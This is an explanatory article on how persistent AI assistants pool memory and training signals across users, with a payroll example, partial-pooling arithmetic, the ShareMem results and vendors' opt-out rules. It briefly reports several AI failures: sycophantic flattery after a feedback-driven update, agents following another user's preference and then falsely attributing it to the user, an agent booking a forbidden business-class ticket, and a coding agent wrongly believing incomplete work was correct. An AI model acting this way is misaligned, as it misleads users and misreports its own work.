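# Pooling memory and learning across users in persistent AI assistants

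## How one user's conversation can affect another user's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A persistent assistant is a product that combines such a model with a way to keep information from past conversations and use it in later ones.

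In most consumer products, that information serves only the person it came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what the assistant may draw on: past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. A "Sources" panel under an answer can show the user which of these contributed, though OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. In Anthropic's Claude, each user's memory has been shared between the chat product and Cowork, where Claude carries out tasks, since August 2026, according to McNeal (2026) in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*. This change does not extend a user's memory to other users.

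Pooling means using what an assistant learned from one user's interactions to respond to other users, by any technical route. The contributor is the user who supplied the information, and the recipient is the user whose answer it later affects. One product can both personalize answers for each user and pool information across users. ChatGPT's memory personalizes answers for the account holder, but OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. The memory settings alone therefore don't show a user everywhere their information can go.

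### What one conversation contains

Suppose an employee's pay slips leave out eleven weeks of overtime, and the company's correction form keeps rejecting the claim. The employee and the assistant work out that the form accepts a correction only after the user voids the old line and re-enters the hours under the original pay date. During the conversation, the employee asks for short answers and names the manager who entered the hours wrongly. The employee also thinks of comparing timesheets with the door-badge log and flagging any week where the two disagree, a check that nobody at the company has tried.

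This conversation contains four kinds of content. The steps for correcting the form are a procedure that works for anyone with the same form. The wish for short answers is a preference. The underpayment and the manager's mistake are personal facts, though the mistake concerns a third party, someone who is mentioned in the conversation but isn't the one using the assistant. The badge-log check is an original, unpublished idea that the employee may want to present under their own name.

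Existing systems already use part of this division. GitHub's Copilot coding assistant has two types of memory. It shares facts about a repository, where a software project is stored, with everyone who has access to both the repository and Copilot's memory feature, but it applies a user's preferences only in that user's own sessions. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a system that keeps procedures from completed work separate from chat memory, which holds preferences, facts and decisions. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a research system that separates reusable experiences from user-specific preferences.

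Neither GitHub's scheme nor Tencent's has a separate place for original ideas, because an idea often looks exactly like a procedure. "Compare timesheets with the badge log" is a reusable instruction, so a system that looks for reusable instructions will save it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) give a scientific example in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. An assistant serving a research group learns one member's preferred methods and parameters for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared playbook. Those settings may imply where the unpublished work is heading, so a colleague who asks about the group's activities can get a summary that reveals it. The example is hypothetical, but the leak it describes requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction.

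Personal facts raise a different problem because people disagree about which ones are private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) includes this disagreement in its test. Each simulated user has nine items of identifying information that are always private, plus one fact for each category in a privacy survey. Real survey responses determine whether that user counts each of these facts as private, so the same category can be private for one person and harmless for another. A rule such as "never share anything about pay" would protect our employee, but it would also block someone who wants colleagues to know about the error.

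### How the content travels

The most direct route is a shared memory, a store of text entries that the assistant writes during some users' sessions and can search while serving others. GitHub (2026) described how this works in Copilot. When the model identifies something likely to matter in future tasks, it calls a tool that writes an entry. Each entry contains a subject, a fact, a reason, and citations to the lines of code that support the fact. When a later session starts in the same repository, the system copies the most recent entries into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The prompt also includes instructions to check the cited lines before relying on an entry, and to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it.

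Retrieval is the middle step, in which the system finds stored entries and places them in the model's input. GitHub's first version took the newest entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that other systems match keywords or compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By comparing embeddings, a system can find an entry about "rejected payroll corrections" for a request about "my overtime claim bouncing", even though the two share no words.

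In the payroll case, the assistant might write "corrections fail unless the user voids the old line first". A colleague who asks about the same form minutes later can benefit from that entry. Because the entry is readable text, an investigator can trace it if the system recorded who was in the session that produced it. Entries can also be deleted. GitHub lets repository owners delete stored facts (other contributors would have to ask an owner), and the system deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. But Lin and colleagues point out that one item can leave derivatives in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and other shared stores, so deleting the visible entry may not remove the information.

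Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this case on users' conversations. It changes the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine which word the model predicts next. Training compares the model's prediction for the next word in a text with the word that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely next time.

Chatting with an assistant does not by itself change the model's weights. In 2024, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an Anthropic engineer's explanation that the model is stored in a file that does not change while it serves users, and that identical copies run on tens of thousands of servers. A conversation can affect the weights only later, if the operator collects it and trains a new version on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*,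 the company further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, and first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data.

OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year after launch, which suggests that the wait for a new version is usually months. Each version reaches all of its users, but any single conversation probably has very little effect on the answers they get. The payroll fix would most likely appear in other users' answers if many employees had struggled with the same form and their conversations had all shifted the model's weights in the same direction.

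Nobody can find the employee's conversation by inspecting the model's weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models do not store copies of their training data, but that answers may sometimes include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. A model might therefore still reveal a fact from the conversation without storing a copy of it. Operators can reduce this risk before release with methods such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training. Removing the information afterwards is hard. Opting out keeps new conversations out of training, but deleting an old one does not change the weights of a model that has already been released.

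Ratings also change the weights, but they convey preferences rather than the facts of a conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Users' reactions can feed into the score. If the employee gives a thumbs-up to a short answer and a thumbs-down to one warning that the claim may be too late, the clicks record what the employee liked, but not the payroll procedure or the eleven weeks of overtime. Combined with millions of other clicks, they can make the assistant briefer and more agreeable for people who wanted neither.

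Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more flattering and more inclined to validate users' doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, among other changes. The company's early assessment was that several of these changes had combined to cause the shift and that user feedback had likely amplified it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday. It withdrew the whole version because no one could pick out the responsible ratings and remove their effect.

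This route can also be much faster than ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the makers of the code editor Cursor turn users' responses to their coding model into reward signals, update all the weights, test the result and release it, in a cycle of about five hours. A developer's irritated response in the morning can therefore affect another user's session that afternoon, although only as one signal in a very large batch.

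The last route is through staff, who read aggregated usage figures, notice a pattern and change the product. This also happened in the April 2025 episode, when OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, then rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) late on the Sunday night. In the payroll case, staff might see a surge of questions about rejected corrections and add a line to the assistant's instructions, or the employer might fix the form. Recipients feel the effect within days. Staff can say what they changed and why, and can change it back, but they can't tell from a usage count which employee contributed to it. A count also won't reveal an original idea such as the badge-log check, but a staff member who opens the transcript can read the idea, and deleting the transcript won't remove it from that person's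 memory.

### Strangers, colleagues and households

How much this matters depends on who receives the answer. Users of a public assistant are usually strangers to one another, so they are unlikely to recognise the employee in a remark about missing overtime, especially if it doesn't include a name, but they are also unlikely to use the same payroll form. Here, pooling happens mostly through training and product changes, and each user's personal memory stays with that user.

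Pooling is both more useful and more dangerous inside an organisation. Colleagues do use the same form, so the procedure is worth sharing. But they also know who works in which department, so "someone in the warehouse was underpaid for eleven weeks" may be enough to identify the person. Vendors are quickly building products for this setting. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announces shared agents built from a team's own knowledge and workflows. SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok assistant, gives everyone on a team the same bot and skills but keeps each person's conversations and memories separate, according to its *Team Bots* (2026). Kerner reports that new entries in Tencent's system are private until someone decides to share them.

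Copilot involves the user in some of that decision. Since May, its permission prompt has shown whether a new entry will be a preference visible only to its owner or a fact visible to all contributors (GitHub, 2026). The documentation for VS Code, a code editor that works with Copilot, tells users not to store secrets or sensitive personal information in memory, because repository facts are "shared, not private notes". Such a warning helps the employee in a dispute about pay only if they notice it at the time.

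In a group or household conversation, the recipient may be in the same room. Ask Home, a feature of Google's home-control app, saves details that someone asks it to remember or confirms, and uses them to personalize the experience for members of the home, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*. Google limits this feature to adult administrators of the home, who can check what it has saved by asking "What do you remember?" If the employee had saved a detail about the missing money, a partner who is also an administrator could learn about it by asking that question. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on shared voice assistants that could reveal one person's sensitive disclosure when somebody else queried the same conversation. It also reviews tests in which models leaked more in multi-party conversations than in comparable one-to-one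 ones.

A product can keep personal memory out of the group altogether. ChatGPT's group chats did so when they launched in November 2025. OpenAI promised in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* that a user's personal memory would never be shared with anyone in the chat. This covered what the assistant already knew about each member, not what people typed into the chat. OpenAI began winding the feature down on July 9, 2026, but members keep access to the history, according to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

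### What pooling offers and what it risks

With pooled memory, the second person to have a problem does not have to solve it from scratch. In a randomized comparison by GitHub, developers merged 90% of the code changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed when it had repository memory, against 83% when it did not. The comparison did not distinguish between what the agent learned from colleagues' sessions and from the developer's own earlier sessions, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from pooling.

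The most familiar risk is cross-user leakage, where a recipient gets information that the contributor or a third party did not want them to have, such as the manager's name. Cross-user contamination occurs when the assistant gives a recipient a worse answer by applying something valid only for the contributor. For example, a worker at another company follows the assistant's suggestion to void a line first, which cancels the claim on that company's form. Homogenization is a loss of variety in answers, wording or opinions across users. It could set in if everyone who asks how to catch payroll errors hears about badge logs and stops looking for other methods. Another risk is the uncredited use of ideas, as when a colleague gets the employee's badge-log check from the assistant, with no name attached, and presents it at a meeting the employee attends.

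## Deciding whether another user's experience will help

An assistant that has just met a user can learn a lot from what worked for other people. After a hundred conversations with that user, it has much less to gain, and lessons from other people can start to displace what the user has said. Partial pooling, an older statistical method for handling this trade-off, shows what determines how much to rely on other people's experience.

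### The arithmetic of partial pooling

Suppose an assistant must guess how detailed an answer a user wants, on a scale where the average user wants a 5. It could average the ratings this user has given so far, but one or two ratings may only reflect a bad mood or an odd question. It could use the average for all users, which is stable but ignores the person asking. Partial pooling mixes the two:

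estimate = w × (the user's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average of all users)

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Here t² is the variance in true preferences between users, and n is the number of observations. The noise in one observation, s², is the variance of a single person's ratings around their true preference. Averaging n observations reduces this noise to s²/n, so w approaches 1 when t² is large compared with s²/n.

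The table uses t² = 1 and s² = 4. The last three columns give each guessing method's expected squared error, averaged over users.

| Observations (n) | Weight on own average (w) | Estimate if the user's own average is 8 | Error, own average only | Error, group average only | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
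| 36 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Pooling helps new users most. With no observations, w is 0 and the assistant can only offer the group's answer (a model trained on many people's conversations likewise gives every new user much the same starting point). After one rating, pooling cuts the expected error from 4 to 0.8. After 36 ratings, it cuts the error only from 0.11 to 0.10, a difference too small to notice.

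The task matters as much as the user's history. On a task where people hardly differ, say t² = 0.01, a user's own average gets a weight of only 0.08 even after 36 observations. With the payroll form, for example, a colleague's successful correction is as informative as the employee's own. On a task where people differ enormously, say t² = 100, a single observation gets a weight of 0.96, so the assistant should believe what the user told it.

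The gains from partial pooling can be modest in real data. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, predicted levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across Minnesota's 85 counties. Some counties had very little data. Lac qui Parle had two measurements, while Anoka had 52, according to University of Toronto course notes on the same survey. Gelman removed one house at a time and predicted its radon level from the rest. The typical error was 0.86 when each county relied on its own data, 0.84 when all counties shared one estimate, and 0.79 with partial pooling.

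The difference was larger when Gelman removed whole counties, which is like an assistant meeting a new user. The error was 0.50 with one estimate for all counties and 0.40 with the partial-pooling model. That model included the uranium level in each county's soil, so its estimate for an unseen county came from counties with similar levels. An assistant could similarly draw on users with the same employer or software before falling back on all users.

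### Users who differ from the average

Partial pooling lowers the average error across users, but it can raise the error for a particular person. The standard example is Roberto Clemente, one of 18 baseball players whose 1970 batting averages statisticians tried to predict from their first 45 turns at bat. He hit .400 in those turns, while the group averaged .265. The pooled prediction for the rest of his season was .290, but he hit .346. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the formula, which pulls every player the same fraction of the way towards the average, however unusual the player is.

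Clemente's own early average missed by almost as much in the other direction, so pooling did little harm in his case. It can do much more harm to users who are far from the average. Suppose a user's true wish is 3 units from the average, with t² = 1 and s² = 4 as before. After four observations, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 2.5, while the user's own average has an error of 1. For a user exactly at the average, pooling reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. An operator who looks only at the average error across users will see an improvement and miss the people pooling made worse off, such as blind users who keep getting procedures that begin "click the blue button".

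Raising t² for everyone would protect unusual users, but it would also give ordinary ones less help. Pericchi and Perez instead replace the usual formula's bell curve, on which extreme people are very rare, with a Cauchy distribution, which makes them more common. The pull towards the average then fades as a person's own data move away from it. This requires data about the person, so it can't help an unusual user on the first day.

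The formula does not apply directly to stored text, because an assistant cannot average two payroll procedures. But it predicts that sharing will help most when users differ little and the recipient has little relevant experience. Tests of shared memory fit this prediction fairly well.

### How ShareMem separates experiences from preferences

ShareMem, the research system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, splits memory according to how much users differ. Each user has a private store of preferences, which other users' agents cannot search, and a private store of experiences, which are procedures with personal details removed. All users also share a pool of experiences. An experience can tell the agent which preference to look up, but should never contain the preference itself. In the payroll case, a shared experience might give the correction steps and tell the agent to explain the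 result at the user's preferred length. The agent would then look up that length in the recipient's own preference store.

Entries reach the pool in two stages. After a session, a language model compares the new evidence with up to five similar entries in that user's own store. It can add, rewrite or delete an entry, or do nothing. If it changes the store, a second step compares that change with similar entries in the shared pool and decides separately whether and how to update the pool. Ten employees who solve the same payroll problem should therefore produce one good entry rather than ten versions of it.

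This tidying improved scores on a coding test by 1.2 to 6.6 points across three runs, compared with a version that only added entries. ShareMem ended the runs with 40, 17 and 1 shared entries, while the other version ended with 462, 467 and 493. A pool with a single entry can't have carried much knowledge between users, so some of the advantage probably came from removing clutter.

When a new task arrives, ShareMem collects up to 25 candidate experiences from each relevant store and puts the best five in the prompt, whether they came from this user or others. It looks first for experiences from the same website or type of task. It also fetches up to ten of this user's preferences, and the agent can search for more as it works. On the coding test, adding experiences, both the user's own and shared ones, raised one model's score by 9.5 points when the agent could keep searching for preferences,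 but by only 1.4 points when it got a single batch at the start.

The researchers tested four models on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In Mind2Web, agents choose the next action on recorded web pages. In VitaBench 2.0, they order food, book services and arrange travel for people whose preferences change. In MemoryCode, they write code that follows rules a user set in earlier sessions. The table shows how many more points the same system scored with the shared pool than with user-only memory.

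| Model | Mind2Web, correct steps | VitaBench 2.0, average success | MemoryCode, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +4.10 | +2.16 | +2.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +3.79 | +2.46 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +2.46 | +1.34 | +1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.35 | +1.25 | +0.94 |

All twelve differences are positive, but most are small compared with the gain from a user's own memory. On VitaBench, Qwen succeeded 7.0% of the time with no memory, 26.9% with the user's own preferences, and 29.1% with the shared pool added. A developer who has time to build only one should build the personal memory.

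### Why the gains shrink

The Mind2Web figures come from a setup that favors sharing. The researchers divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that one user had all the practice tasks for a website and another had all its test tasks. Recipients therefore had no experience of their own with the site. When they reassigned the tasks so that recipients had relevant experience for about 50% of them, Qwen's gain fell from 4.10 points to 1.30, and at 99% it was −0.13. The formula predicts the same pattern as n grows.

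The practice material also consisted of human demonstrations, which a deployed assistant rarely gets. In another test, the researchers replaced the demonstrations with a model's own recorded attempts, including its mistakes. The share of correct steps fell from 46.6% to 40.7% with shared memory and from 41.9% to 40.4% with user-only memory. Shared memory's advantage therefore shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3, which is probably the paper's most important result for anyone thinking of building such a system. The smaller drop for user-only memory doesn't necessarily mean it is more robust to bad evidence, because its entries came from other websites and already had less influence on the answer.

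Filtering out bad attempts helps only up to a point. The researchers also ran a version that started with no memories and stored an attempt only if enough of its steps were correct. Raising the required share of correct steps from 50% to 99.9% cut the stored attempts from 192 to 34 and the websites they covered from 58 to 15. Success with shared memory peaked at 39.0% with a 90% threshold, then fell to 37.8% at the strictest setting. Filtering would be harder for a deployed assistant, because most users' tasks don't come with an answer key like the benchmark's.

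Research on agent "skills", written instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, also finds that whether a lesson helps depends on its quality. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent session wrote instructions and a fresh session used them. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no instructions, whereas human-curated instructions raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. However, the automatic method for optimizing instructions in *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) beat the human-curated set on the same benchmark, scoring 60.7% against 56.4%.

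Learning from a stronger model's verified work also helps. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled skills from runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and gave them to other models, whose pass rates on a set of banking tasks rose from 13.1–46.4% to 21.6–52.8%. This research tests whether instructions written in one session help in another, but none of it pools lessons across users.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pools lessons across users and checks each one before sharing it. Eight simulated users worked through tasks by day. At night the system proposed changes to a shared set of skills, ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and kept a change only if the new version did better. Over six days, scores rose from 22.7% to 34.6% on search tasks and from 24% to 32% on safety tasks.

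Some of those gains may be noise. According to the paper's log, the last 4.6 points of the search gain and the entire safety gain appeared after nights when no new skill entered the pool and the system had only rerun the existing ones. If a system keeps the best of several noisy runs, its score will climb even when nothing has improved. The gains after the first night look more reliable. On search tasks, they followed a new rule to check that a file exists before reading it, which is useful to almost anyone. Ma and colleagues also measured progress against the first day rather than against users with separate memories, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from pooling.

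### When agents apply someone else's preference

Another version of ShareMem shared preferences as well as experiences. It reserved at least seven of the ten preference slots for the recipient's own preferences when there were enough to fill them, and labeled the rest as coming from other users. Its average success was lower than that of the version that shared only experiences for all four models, by 0.2 to 3.2 points on VitaBench and 1.3 to 7.6 points on MemoryCode. With Gemma on MemoryCode, it scored 50.1, below the 56.9 scored when the agent had only the user's own preferences and no experiences.

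Part of the reason is that agents sometimes followed the wrong person's wishes. The VitaBench prompt told them not to copy another user's exact preferences into their final actions, and the MemoryCode prompt said that other users' rules must not override the current user's. Even so, one agent ordered a hot milk tea for someone whose memory specified extra ice, because another user had once ordered the same drink hot. It then attributed the choice to the recipient's earlier preference. Another agent booked and paid for a business-class ticket to Seoul when the task required economy.

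To find out how common this was, the researchers had a model screen the failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. The same model then judged each suspicious case three more times, and the researchers counted only the cases where all three judgments agreed. They confirmed misuse in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, or about 3.4% of failures on each. Gemma's rate on MemoryCode was 10.7%. The true rates could be higher, because nobody measured how many cases the screening missed.

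Even a 3% rate may be a problem, because users can't easily spot these errors. A person told that the tea is hot "as you prefer" may assume that the assistant misremembered and try to correct a preference that was never in their own store. Keeping other people's preferences out of the search prevents this more reliably than labels do. It doesn't exclude a preference hidden inside a shared procedure, so some systems also clean entries before storing them.

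No real users took part in these tests. Mind2Web's users were labels that the researchers attached to tasks, VitaBench's 56 users came with the benchmark, and each MemoryCode dialogue counted as one user. Benchmark designers therefore decided how much users differ, which a deployed assistant would have to find out. GitHub's randomized comparison involved real developers, and the benefit varied by product. The seven-point rise was for its coding agent. For its code reviewer, developers gave positive feedback on 77% of comments with memory and 75% without.

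### When everyone needs the same answer

Pooling should work best when the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. *Experience Scaling* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with exam questions. Several copies of the Llama-3 model answered questions on the same topic, condensed what they had learned into short entries, and sent these to a common store. Accuracy rose over several rounds in all four subjects, then leveled off. However, the questions were repeated, so some of the gain may come from remembering answers. The researchers also didn't test copies that each kept a separate store.

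Another of their experiments is better evidence that experience carries over. They built a store from 80% of a set of high-school biology questions and tested the model on the other 20%. Accuracy was 4.6% higher than with no store and 3% higher than with the raw records the entries came from. The gain is useful but small, given that the questions were all on the same topic and didn't involve personal preferences.

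Even here, the store could become too large. Yin and colleagues deliberately overfilled it by running each question 100 times, then merged entries that used similar words. Light merging generally improved accuracy, but heavy merging removed details that the model needed. The exception was college biology, where accuracy fell after merging, perhaps because the questions were too specific for a general summary to help much.

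The largest gains come from a commercial system. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, studied a content-moderation service that processes about 12 billion tokens, or pieces of words, per day. Its model classifies each message using a detailed set of safety categories. Sun and Zhang compared several ways of using a store of more than 105,000 short lessons, drawn from labeled past cases, on 1,500 test messages.

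| What the model received | Accuracy | Time per request | Harmless messages flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past experience | 46.7% | 0.29 s | 6.4% |
| Randomly chosen lessons | 57.0% | 0.29 s | 4.4% |
| One short summary for every request | 69.4% | 0.30 s | 5.2% |
| Ten lessons retrieved for each request | 82.1% | 0.58 s | 7.1% |

These gains are much larger than ShareMem's. One likely reason is that the company's policy determines the correct category, so a lesson from one message applies to every similar message, whoever wrote it. Random lessons also helped, which suggests that the model benefited simply from seeing how the company makes decisions. Retrieval helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as the small model in the table, raising Sonnet's accuracy from 67.6% to 90.4%.

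But retrieval doubled the response time and flagged more harmless messages than the summary did. One came from someone who had put their head down on a desk and cried without anyone noticing. The model had correctly treated this as ordinary sadness, but after retrieving similarly worded lessons about mental-health emergencies, it rated the message as higher risk. This is the Clemente problem again, because the lessons were right for most messages like this one.

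Retrieving more lessons didn't always help. Accuracy rose from 65.8% with one lesson to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with thirty, while the time per request grew to 0.81 seconds. In a separate task, the model had to choose the right software tool for a request. Going from five lessons to ten raised accuracy there by only 0.1 points and more than doubled the response time. On difficult science questions, retrieval made the model faster by shortening its answers, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

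Which method is fastest also depends on whether the server reuses earlier calculations. Many servers can save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The fixed summary took 0.30 seconds with this feature on and 4.90 with it off, while retrieval took 0.58 and 1.49. A company that tested the two methods with the feature off could easily choose the slower one for servers that have it on.

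Sun and Zhang measured only the cost of using an existing store, but building one also costs money. ShareMem used 3.76 million tokens to process the histories in 60 MemoryCode dialogues. Sending every raw session directly to the shared pool would have used 7.43 million.

### A test for each entry

An entry that helps most recipients may not be worth sharing if it seriously harms the others. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in a simulated science environment. It retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, followed it word for word, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Without memory, the agent solved the task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found less obvious failures in coding agents. For example, a remembered way of checking code could lead an agent to believe its work was correct when it had missed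 part of the specification.

A simple inequality captures the decision. Let p be the share of retrievals in which the entry really applies, g the average benefit when it does, h the average harm when it doesn't, and c the cost of storing and retrieving it, per use. The entry is worth sharing if

p × g > (1 − p) × h + c

The benefit g should be the improvement over what the recipient would get from the model and their own memory alone. If the recipient already has the same procedure, g is close to zero, as it was for ShareMem users who already had experience with the website.

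Suppose the payroll tip saves 20 minutes when it applies. At a company with a different form, it cancels the claim, which takes 180 minutes to sort out. If retrieving the tip takes negligible time, it must apply more than 90% of the time to be worth sharing. If only 80% of the people who receive it use the right form, it saves an average of 16 minutes per use and wastes 36, so the assistant shouldn't share it. But if the entry names the company and the version of the form, and the assistant checks both first, the share of recipients with the right form might rise to 98%. The tip then saves an average of 19.6 minutes per use and wastes 3.6.

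An operator can estimate these numbers by replaying past tasks from people other than the contributor, with and without the entry, while leaving each person's own memory switched on. The sample should include tasks that only look similar to the contributor's, since the entry does its harm there. The operator should also measure the result separately for groups that differ from the majority, because a good average can hide a bad result for them. If only the contributor has had such a task, the operator has nothing to test the entry on and little reason to share it yet.

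In the payroll conversation, the employee's wish for short answers fails the test because many colleagues want something else. The manager's mistake also fails, because knowing about it would help almost nobody fill in the form. The badge-log check passes easily because it could find missing pay for everyone in the building. But the inequality includes only benefits and harms to recipients, so it leaves out the employee's claim to credit for the idea.

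## Getting permission to reuse what users say

The employee's payroll fix could help everyone in the building, but neither the employee nor the manager whose mistake came up in the same conversation agreed to share it. A useful permission would specify whose information it covers, what kinds of content can be shared, by what route, with whom, and for how long. For example, the employee might gladly let colleagues see the correction steps through a shared memory until the form changes, but refuse to let anyone at work see the underpayment. The employee might also want to be consulted before the badge-log idea is shared.

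Most consumer assistants offer something much cruder, a switch for model training. The switch covers one way of reusing what users say, and it applies equally to the payroll steps, the missing money and the manager's name. The recipients are whoever uses a later model, and the permission has no real end date for conversations a model has already learned from.

### What the training switch does

In 2025, King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. This is least certain for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside the chatbot. The study covered what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. The disclosures were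 also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were spread over at least six documents.

In 2025, Anthropic joined the others in training on consumer chats unless users opt out. It had previously required users to opt in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose in a pop-up, after which they couldn't continue without choosing (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The switch was already on, as Tom's Guide reported in *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, so anyone who clicked through without reading agreed to training and to letting Anthropic keep new chats for five years instead of 30 days.

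The table compares five assistants using OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and help pages from Microsoft and xAI (2025), the company behind Grok at the time. The Grok entry is the oldest, from May 2025.

| Assistant | Training on personal chats | Ways to keep one chat out of training | Business accounts |
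|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Temporary chat, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days | Off by default |
| Claude | On unless the user turns it off | Incognito chat | Off unless the customer opts in |
| Gemini | On while "Keep activity" is on | Temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours | Separate terms may apply |
| Copilot | On by default, with exceptions | Using Copilot while signed out | Off |
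| Grok | On unless the user turns it off | Private Chat, which xAI deletes within 30 days | Off |

Microsoft doesn't train on signed-out Copilot chats, but xAI warned that signed-out Grok users in some regions outside the EU and UK had no way to opt out. Microsoft also excludes users under 18 and everyone in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea, from training.

Temporary chats are less private than the name suggests. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can use existing ones if the user leaves personalization on. If the user saves a temporary chat, the account's normal training setting applies to it. Google's human reviewers may still read temporary Gemini chats for safety reasons.

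Vendors don't train their models on business accounts' data by default, while ordinary users must find a setting to get the same protection. King and colleagues object to this two-tier arrangement. But the protection covers only training. An employer can still set up a shared memory, which may expose what an employee tells the assistant to coworkers.

### What opting out leaves untouched

Opting out mostly affects the future. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company also keeps stored chats out of future training runs, though it doesn't remove them from runs that have started or models it has finished. Microsoft's promise has become narrower. Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (November 2024) quoted the company as saying that opting out excluded "past, present, and future" data,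 but Microsoft's current controls page mentions only future conversations.

Rating a response can undo an opt-out for the whole conversation, which few people would expect. If the employee has turned training off but gives a thumbs-down to the warning about a late claim, OpenAI may train on everything in that chat, including the underpayment and the manager's name. Google can collect even more. With Keep activity off, feedback on one Gemini answer can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, plus uploads and material from connected apps. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

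Safety is another exception. Anthropic may train its safety models on chats that its automated checks flag, whatever the user's setting. OpenAI makes an exception for Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, and may use those sessions to improve its models even when the user has opted out. Such exceptions are easier to justify than exceptions for general product improvement, since people who misuse an assistant would be the most likely to opt out. But safety checks can also flag chats from frightened or confused users.

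A user's settings may also stop applying to a chat once the company has removed identifying details from it. Gemini's settings don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. The user's protection then depends on how well the chat was de-identified, which the user can't check.

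Some settings also cover less than their names suggest. Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change the separate setting for working environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On the social network X, users can opt out of having their data used to build and fine-tune Grok, but X warns that a deployed model still learns from their interactions with Grok-powered features such as recommendations.

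Users who opt out can also lose features. Turning off the Keep activity setting disconnects Gemini from apps such as Google Workspace and makes its task-running feature unavailable. Someone who relies on Gemini to search their email therefore has to choose between that and keeping their chats out of training.

### Who reads the chats

Users who let a company train on their chats usually also let people read them. Google has reviewers assess whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. According to TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, Google displayed an unusually direct message in the app: "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI."

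OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to open chats for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, helping users or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models. Users can opt out only of having their chats opened to improve models. OpenAI logs every access. Microsoft doesn't let users opt out of human review of Copilot chats, because reviewers investigate suspected violations of its rules. It also has outside research organizations examine conversation logs, for example to study searches for extremist content.

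Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this doesn't remove a name that someone typed into the conversation. King and colleagues describe an investigation in which journalists interviewed contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

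### Consent and legitimate interests in Europe

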